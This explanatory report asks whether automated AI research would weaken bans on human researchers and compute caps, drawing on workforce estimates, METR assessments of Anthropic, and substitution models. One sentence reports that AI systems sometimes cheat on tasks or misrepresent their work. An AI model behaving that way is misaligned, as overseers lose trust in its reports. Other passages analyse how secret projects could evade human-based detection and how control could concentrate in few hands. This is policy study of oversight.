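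Training models to obey the law might not be enough either. Forethought expects developers to face pressure to do this, particularly for systems used by governments and armies. But a government running a secret programme can tell its models that the programme is lawful. Human scientists have believed such assurances too, but they can disagree about them, whereas copies of one model are likely to react similarly.

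### How many researchers could one company run?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single frontier developer's existing compute could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers". Frontier companies currently employ thousands. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who both work at frontier developers.

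Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's compute for running models can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan, Winter and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10¹³ by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

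The estimate assumes that AI systems will reach expert level at AI research, which they have not yet done in every area. It also assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If they had to reason for much longer to match an expert, the same chips would support fewer of them. But even if an expert-level system needed a thousand times as many tokens for a day's work, the estimate would still be 20,000 researchers, more than any frontier company employs.

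The calculation also treats all the compute OpenAI uses to run models as available for research. Most of that compute currently serves customers, so a company that wanted millions of automated researchers would have to give up much of its income. A government project would not face this tradeoff because it would have no customers.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, estimated that OpenAI's chips could match the output of about 7 million human workers on tasks that AI systems could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The interval is wide because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. If a token is equivalent to about one word of human thought, at 380 words a minute, the chips could match 80 million workers. An estimate based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people a known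 time gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI also divides the available compute by a rough estimate of the human brain's compute, which gives a much lower figure of about 100,000. Even that is about ten times the number of people who worked at all the frontier laboratories combined, which was roughly 10,000.

These estimates describe one of the largest computing fleets in the world, and a secret project would have far fewer chips. But they work out at about 15 digital workers per H100 chip, given Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 H100s to run its models. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s undeclared. A cluster of that size could run about 230 digital workers at Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% interval of 13 to 10,000. The real number would probably be lower, because large companies get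 more out of each chip by handling many requests together. The cluster would also have no capacity left for experiments. Even so, a limit that is strict for training could still allow a lot of research labour.

The automated workforce would also grow without hiring. When researchers find a way to run a model with less compute, the same chips can run more copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that after full automation, the current pace of such improvements would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or a few years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

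### If AI labour can replace people

A simplified example shows how an automated workforce would weaken a ban. Suppose that AI systems and people can do exactly the same research tasks, so that their labour adds up, and that compute for experiments is unlimited. If the AI systems supply *k* times as much labour as the human workforce, a ban that removes 95 percent of the people reduces total research labour by a fraction of 0.95 ÷ (1 + *k*).

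| AI labour compared with the human workforce | Fall in total labour when 95 percent of people stop |
|---|---|
| None | 95 percent |
| Equal | 47.5 percent |
| 10 times | About 9 percent |
| 100 times | About 0.9 percent |
| 1,000 times | About 0.1 percent |

The ban loses half its effect once AI labour equals human labour. If AI systems supply ten times as much labour as humans, a government could enforce the ban almost perfectly and barely slow the work. The low end of the range estimated by Chan, Winter and colleagues is 2 million automated researchers, 400 times the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues count at all the top AI companies combined. At that ratio, removing 95 percent of the people would reduce total labour by about a quarter of one percent.

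Progress does not depend only on the amount of labour. Ten thousand copies of one model may try the same ideas and make the same mistakes, and some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available. Chan, Winter and colleagues also consider the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. If AI systems were the mediocre researchers, losing the best people would slow progress much more than the table indicates. Adding human and AI labour together makes sense only if the AI systems are about as good as the people the ban removes.

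### If some tasks still need people

AI systems may become very good at most research tasks but remain unable to do a few others. Human and AI labour then can't simply be added together, because the work cannot move forward until someone has done the remaining tasks.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering formulated in 1967, the part of a job that engineers cannot speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If that part takes a tenth of the original time, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that AI cannot speed up.

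Suppose that AI systems do a share *a* of the work that research used to require, with enough AI labour that this share causes no delay, and that people do the rest. Suppose also that a ban leaves a share *h* of the original human labour, that the remaining researchers concentrate on the tasks that need people, and that compute for experiments is unlimited. Each step forward then takes 1 − *a* times as much human labour as before, so research moves at *h* ÷ (1 − *a*) times its pace before either automation or the ban.

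The table sets *h* at 5 percent. Its last column shows how long better methods would take to close a hundredfold gap between a dangerous model and a training threshold, if efficiency improves tenfold a year at a pace of 1. That tenfold rate is Anson Ho's best guess for 2026.

| Share of the work AI systems do | Pace without a ban | Pace with 5 percent of human labour left | Time to close a hundredfold gap under the ban |
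|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.05 | 40 years |
| 50 percent | 2 | 0.1 | 20 years |
| 90 percent | 10 | 0.5 | 4 years |
| 95 percent | 20 | 1 | 2 years |
| 99 percent | 100 | 5 | About 5 months |

In every row, the ban makes research twenty times slower than it would otherwise be, because removing people slows the whole process as long as any essential task still needs them. By that measure, the ban works as well at 99 percent automation as it does with none. The table doesn't support the idea that partial automation makes restrictions on people pointless.

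But a government that wants to keep a training threshold useful for decades cares about how fast methods actually improve. With no automation, the ban gives it 40 years before the hundredfold gap closes. At 95 percent automation, research under the ban is as fast as it was before any automation or ban, and the government has only two years. At 99 percent, research is five times as fast as that, even though the ban still removes 95 percent of the people and research still depends on people.

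The restricted pace reaches the original pace when the automated share equals 1 − *h*. Scher guesses that a ban would cut human effort to between 1 and 10 percent. At 10 percent, research would return to its original pace once 90 percent of it was automated, and at 1 percent, once 99 percent was. Stricter enforcement helps, but with diminishing returns. Reducing human effort from 10 percent to 1 percent would be remarkable, yet it would only offset an increase in automation from 90 to 99 percent.

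Once AI systems do 100 percent of the tasks, the formula would require dividing by zero and no longer applies. Something other than human labour, most likely compute, then sets the pace of research. By this calculation, the ban goes from slowing research twentyfold to not slowing it at all when AI systems take over the last task. The real change would probably be more gradual, because a laboratory short of people could let an AI system do a task badly instead of waiting for an expert to do it well. A ban would therefore lose some of its proportional effect before automation was complete.

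It is unclear whether AI systems will ever be able to do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research by separating how much work AI systems can do with a given amount of compute from the share of tasks they can do at all. By assumption, that share always stays below 100 percent, so people remain necessary. Greater efficiency only gives a laboratory more AI labour for tasks that AI systems can already do. When people are the bottleneck, a banned project therefore gains little from running twice as many copies of its AI system, but would gain a great deal from a system that can take over one more human task.

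The effect of a ban on experts also depends on which tasks are left. If the novel part of research stays with people, as the argument of *The Novelty Bottleneck* implies, that work requires rare judgement, and a ban would still affect the people a project needs. If what remains is work like approving purchases or replacing broken hardware, a laboratory could give it to almost anyone. Even if the experts stopped, the laboratory would have all the human labour it needed, and *h* would be close to 1 again.

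Both calculations leave out the compute researchers use to test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) treats research effort as a combination of human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments. If that compute is scarce, the faster paces in the table are impossible. A pace of 100 would close the hundredfold gap in about a week, which is hard to believe when a single training run can take three months.

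### Someone still owns the data centre

The best reason to doubt that automation defeats restrictions on people is that people still control the data centres. Someone owns the chips, pays for the electricity and decides what the models should work on, and a court can send that person to prison. A ban could forbid anyone to commission AI research as well as to do it. The police might even find this easier to enforce, because they would be watching a few executives with a lot to lose instead of tens of thousands of researchers.

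The objection is largely right about established companies. Inspectors know where these companies are, and company directors generally obey the law, so automation would do little to weaken a ban on their research. A company that would have told its engineers to stop work under a ban could also tell its AI systems to stop.

A sponsor with a goal and money can commission research without being able to recognise a promising idea or work out why an experiment failed, as long as he has people or machines to do the work. While the work needs people, a government can stop a sponsor who doesn't fear the law by deterring the hundreds of people he would have to hire, who do fear it. Once he can use AI systems instead, the government has to deter or catch the sponsor himself, which may be difficult if he is a head of state.

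He would also have fewer potential witnesses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain that checks based on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, work because large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people. OpenAI, for example, named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If, for illustration, each participant in a secret project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent with 287 participants, about 40 percent with 50, and less than 10 percent with 10. The chance for a small group would probably be even lower in practice, because its leader could choose the most loyal people and keep them under surveillance.

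Even partial automation would let a project use far fewer researchers. If AI systems did 99 percent of the work and people did the rest, 50 researchers could accomplish as much as the roughly 5,000 at the top companies did before. Five could do the work of 500, and a rival government that might notice 50 leading researchers disappearing would have more trouble noticing five.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept that automation could make such checks less effective, but expect some people to remain. A project would still have leaders, workers to build and maintain its data centres, and perhaps people to oversee the AI systems. The published lists of contributors leave out most builders and suppliers, so there are more potential witnesses than names on the lists. An electrician who helped build a secret data centre could report it, and if the law required its owner to declare it, that report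 would be enough to justify an inspection. But an electrician who worked on a declared data centre with a lawful purpose could not tell whether some of its chips were doing banned research.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer do the hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors. Those researchers could also fail to recognise a violation. An engineer who writes a new training algorithm knows what it is for, while a manager who reads summaries from a thousand AI systems may not.

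Automation would also increase the number of people able to break the rules. Scher expects academics and others with few resources to progress slowly, through contributions from many people, unless they find a fundamentally new approach. With a research-capable model, they would need far fewer collaborators. Lack of expertise would no longer stop the millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI, though most would remain harmless because they have no large stock of chips.

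Governments would gain the most from automated research. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, its biological weapons program, for years despite its huge staff, and a state with automated researchers would have far fewer people to recruit and keep quiet. It would still need model weights and chips, so a law against commissioning research would be only as strong as other governments' ability to detect and control them.

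### Control in fewer hands

Dependence on researchers also limits the leaders of lawful AI projects. Chan, Padarath and colleagues write that if automation leads to far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them from inside or outside the company. They present this as a possibility and have no measurements of it. They write that automation could also improve oversight by freeing researchers from routine work and giving them more time to supervise AI systems. To find out which effect is larger, they propose that companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers divide their time and what their AI systems have permission to do.

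Chan, Winter and colleagues extend the concern to governments. They argue that checks within and between states work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else, and that a sudden acceleration of AI research could give one company or state that ability. They add that rivals who expected this might threaten or take preemptive action.

Some of the support for restraint has so far come from the people it would restrict, including the company employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. Companies take their views seriously partly because they cannot build new models without these employees. A company with a model that can do the research could keep building new models even if many of the signatories left.

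## How much AI research can AI systems do without people today?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI did not yet work fully on its own in any part of the company's research that it had measured. If the company's researchers had all stopped work that month, its AI systems could probably have finished many of the experiments and programming tasks already under way, but nobody would have chosen the next ones or checked the results. It is harder to say how much of the work depended on those people. Taken at face value, the available figures for the automated share range from a quarter to more than nine tenths.

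### What the companies report

Anthropic's figures come from its R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any human. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes level 3 as AI doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of models, led 26 percent of the work. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, so people were still closely directing the AI in roughly two thirds of the work.

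Without researchers, no one would have directed the level 3 work. Level 4 work could have continued until the models finished their current tasks, but someone has to write the prompt and catch the mistakes. So the 26 percent figure for August is closer to an upper limit on the work that would have continued than to an estimate of it. Level 5 requires much more. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

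Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. A model may be a poor judge of how much help another copy of itself needed. Accounts also differ on when the rise began. Raj and Mint give less than 1 percent in February; Chan, Winter and colleagues give 1 percent in March; and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the share as "effectively nothing" at the start of the year. These differences hardly matter, because in every account the share rose from almost zero to a quarter in about half a year.

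According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

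Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate how much research output had grown as a result of researchers producing eight times as much code. It must have grown by less than eight times, because coding is only part of research and people tend to use more of anything that becomes easier to produce. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps) had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. An AI system checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa did.

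In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees using the most capable internal model put the factor at around 12 on average in informal Slack polls and interviews.

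Self-reports like these are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions, and an informal Slack poll is unlikely to provide better evidence than the survey did.

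In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system still needs people to decide what it works on.

Anthropic again used a copy of Claude to judge programming sessions, counting a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. By this standard, the success rate on the most open-ended problems reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

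### An outside look at Anthropic

The most thorough independent check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, but saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

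Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If its researchers left, a laboratory might therefore continue most of its work but lose the contributions that matter most for the next model.

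Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish says this is because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

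METR and Anthropic also disagree about how far the automation of AI research had gone by the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### What the independent tests found

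METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, 90 minutes a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's figure for the later Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours.

METR could give only a lower bound because the model was near the upper limit of what its existing tasks could measure. To find where a model starts to fail, testers need tasks it fails and need to know how long those tasks take people. For tasks lasting weeks, that means paying experts for weeks of work. Estimates near that limit are also fragile. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to 12 after correcting a statistical mistake. Metavert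 found no horizons for several newer models as of October 2026. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

Time horizons are mostly measured on software tasks with a clear goal. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that current benchmarks in general focus on software engineering and largely leave out other parts of research, such as generating ideas and choosing among them. Good scores may also not translate into real productivity when models have to work within an organisation.

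Another METR test comes closer to measuring the kind of progress that weakens a training threshold. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further one percent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the code from after the 78th record and a budget of up to $10,000 each, which would pay for an improvement of about four percent if humans did the work. The agents made only small contributions.

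This result seems inconsistent with one of Anthropic's. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting points probably explain much of the difference, because contestants had already removed the obvious inefficiencies from the speedrun code, whereas Anthropic's code still had room for a 52-fold gain. AI systems seem to find available improvements very quickly, but the speedrun is weak evidence that they can find new ones after experts have searched hard.

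In both of these tests, people had set the goal in advance. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with its own ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, and writes and reviews the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. This shows that a system can carry out every step of the research cycle, but the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so the result doesn't show that the system does them well enough to advance the field.

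Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that the best AI systems can do AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. They base this on METR's time horizons, OpenAI's own figures and PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can post-train a language model by themselves. But they also list serious weaknesses. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. So even the engineering part of AI research would stall in places without people to help.

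### Deciding what to try

AI systems have automated more of the engineering in research than the choice of goals, and people still make most of the decisions about what to pursue. Anthropic says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal.

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but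 people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Claude is getting better at the smaller decisions that come up all the time during research. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's step 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. The comparison favors Claude because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the improvement between models is more informative than either percentage.

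Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI systems can produce ideas in bulk and that the difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to spot exceptional ideas.

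Anthropic responds to this objection that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Inventions like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, work that Claude now does well. This is a reasonable description of much algorithmic progress, and it is a problem for a research restriction. The compute needed to reach a given score is easy to measure, so a secret project trying to reduce it would have a clear goal and need less human judgement than most research. However, the speedrun also had a clear, measurable goal, and the agents achieved little there.

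### When might people stop being needed?

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. In the most cited extrapolation, Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that if the recent pace holds, AI systems will be able by mid-2028 to complete research projects that take people months. They call this extrapolation tentative, and it depends heavily on the doubling time. The table starts from the 12-hour time horizon measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and runs to June 2028, counting 40 hours to a working week.

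| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Length of task in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Chan, Winter and colleagues, trend since 2024 | Nearly 4 years |
| 129 days | METR's fit for the period after 2023, as given by Metavert | About 7 months |
| 7 months | The earlier trend | About 5 weeks |

A model would complete these tasks half the time. It might still be useful to a laboratory that can run many copies, provided someone or something can identify the successful attempts.

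Some people expect full automation sooner. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Company targets like these are partly statements of ambition, and companies that need investors have a reason to be optimistic.

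*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same trend, gives reasons why the faster growth might not last. If it came from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, it may last little more than another year. If it came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, that source could run out too. Time horizons would then go back to doubling every seven months. By the post's calculation, two years of faster growth would still leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. The post considers a slowdown that starts in 2026, but there is little sign of one so far. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

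Anthropic does not rule out that progress could stall. More computing power and data might not give AI systems the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case getting past that point would require a new idea. The company considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve. However, judgement about what to work on is among the hardest capabilities to measure.

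Most of the frontier-company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that working inside the laboratories had let them watch earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that these companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and some at the companies acknowledged that believers are more likely to join. The interviews can't settle who is right, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample was not random, and the models of 2026 did not yet exist. One company researcher said then that AI systems might need another five doublings in task length to reach 40-hour tasks. By the following spring, METR had measured a task length of at least 16 hours.

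Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Anthropic was already doing something similar by the time of METR's assessment, having trained three models since the summer that it had not released. Tests of public models can therefore understate what a laboratory can do.

### How large is the automated share?

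The effect of a ban on human research depends on *a*, the share of researchers' former work that AI systems now do. None of the published figures measures *a* directly, but reported productivity gains give a rough estimate. A researcher who produces *m* times as much spends 1/*m* as much labour on each result as before, so the automated share is 1 − 1/*m*.

| Measure at Anthropic | Reported value | Implied share of work automated |
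|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26 percent | 26 percent |
| Kwa's minimum for researcher output, second quarter of 2026 | More than 2 times | More than 50 percent |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 times | 75 percent |
| Merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | More than 80 percent | More than 80 percent, for code only |
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | About 12 times | About 92 percent |

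If a ban left 5 percent of human labour, research would run at about 7 percent of its pre-automation pace at the lowest value and 60 percent at the highest. If the ban left 10 percent, research at the highest value would be slightly faster than before automation. Depending on the value, the ban could still work very well or have nearly stopped working.

The top of the range is probably too high. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with staff being twelve times as productive, although scarce computing power may explain part of the gap. Poll respondents also had to imagine doing their present work without AI, and much of that work exists only because AI made it easy. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person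 four years. Anthropic had long put off such work, and without AI nobody would have worked on it for four years. Such work raises the measured share done by AI without replacing any of the research that people did before. As one reader commented on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measuring the fraction of work done by AI ignores how having AI changes what work a company does.

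The 26 percent figure could be too low as an estimate of *a* because it leaves out everything AI does at level 3, where a researcher may need only a fraction of the time the work used to take. It could also be too high, because it counts tasks as led by AI even when people still supervise them, and supervision may take up much of an expert's day. A laboratory could get a better estimate by taking most of the researchers off a project for some weeks and comparing its progress with that of a fully staffed project.

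## Would a shortage of computing power still hold automated research back?

The main objection to Barnett's argument is that AI systems can replace researchers but not experiments. Experiments run on chips, which governments can count and control. If a chip shortage alone would hold research back, a government would lose little when limits on human researchers stopped working.

Developers use research compute to run experiments, to run AI systems that do research, and to train the final model. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the final training runs behind its products took 10 percent. No company has published how much of its research budget goes to running AI systems that do research, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of research compute used by its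 coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

A training threshold limits the size of a single run, so most experiments fall below it. To slow them, a government would have to limit the total compute available for research. How low that limit must be depends on how much compute it takes to find a better method.

### What past inventions needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop methods that developers actually use. He drew a list of 36 pre-training innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail, and from the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he read the original paper and estimated the total number of operations needed to train all the models in it.

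He also recorded how much hardware the researchers had, because some methods need many chips at once but little computation in total. Testing ZeRO, a technique for splitting training across many chips, took negligible computation but used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible computation.

About half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. The same is true if total operations had been capped at around 10²¹ FLOP, Scher's estimate of the amount used to train the 2019 model GPT-2.

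An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and a reasonable guess is that researchers get 40 percent of that in practice. Eight of these chips would then perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and reach 10²¹ FLOP in about 3.6 days. They could repeat the published experiments behind the transformer, which took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, in three and a half hours.

These figures leave out failed experiments, since researchers rarely publish them. If every experiment had worked the first time, eight H100s would have needed about 65 days to produce the half of Barnett's list that took the least computing power. With ten failures for every success, each using as much computing power as the success, it would have taken two years, and with a hundred, 18 years. Barnett also counted only the first paper on each method, so he missed later work that checked whether the method still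 worked in larger models. He had no data on closed models, and he left out post-training.

In one respect, though, the figures overstate how much compute research needs, because the researchers had plenty and little reason to save it. If their compute were capped, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that work on small machines.

Barnett also found that the computation used to develop an innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, leaving aside cases where it was negligible. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used will be about 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need almost ten years to perform that many operations. But researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether they need to or not, so the trend may partly reflect their growing budgets. Barnett concludes that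 caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though he thinks caps at the 2028 levels might slow it.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

A method can take few resources to invent and still need a great deal of compute to be useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than chips improved over a similar period. They estimate an improvement of about 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. Transformers and a better ratio of data to model size account for 88 percent of that improvement on a logarithmic scale.

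The transformer fits both sets of findings. Its inventors needed little compute, but by this extrapolation it was worth a factor of about 350 at the 2023 scale.

Scale also affects whether researchers recognise a good idea. A method that looks modest in a small model might be excellent in a large one, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute could therefore keep researchers from discovering such methods. Conversely, Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in larger ones.

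This is good evidence that compute matters, but the study's small scales are very small. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft agreement would leave undeclared, perform 10¹⁶ operations in less than two seconds and could perform 1.3 × 10²² in a little over three weeks. So even that cluster could have captured most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. A shortage of chips would mainly rule out future methods whose benefits appear at still larger scales.

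### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply the company's research labour by 900. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

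The researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, far less than 900 times. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

They disagreed about how much better the copies could use those chips. More labour could catch subtle bugs, choose better experiments and stop failing ones early. Some expected large gains from this, while others thought good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. They expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, because writing the code is usually the slowest part of a small experiment.

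Five people recruited through the interviewers' own contacts are a poor sample, and they were guessing about a situation nobody has seen. Compute also keeps growing in the scenario, and the gain would presumably be smaller if compute were fixed.

### Can labour replace experiments?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. For a baker, two brands of flour are substitutes, while flour and ovens are complements. If research labour and compute are substitutes, a laboratory short of chips can compensate by putting more thought into each experiment. If they are complements, a million automated researchers who are short of chips will spend most of their time waiting for results.

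Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true. They write research effort as

*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *K* is research compute, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions.

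The table applies this formula to a laboratory that gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute for experiments, assuming equal weights. The value of 0.83 comes from an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which calculates that at this value even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
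|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, baseline) | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 (Forethought's example) | 6 times | About 30 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate) | No change | No change |

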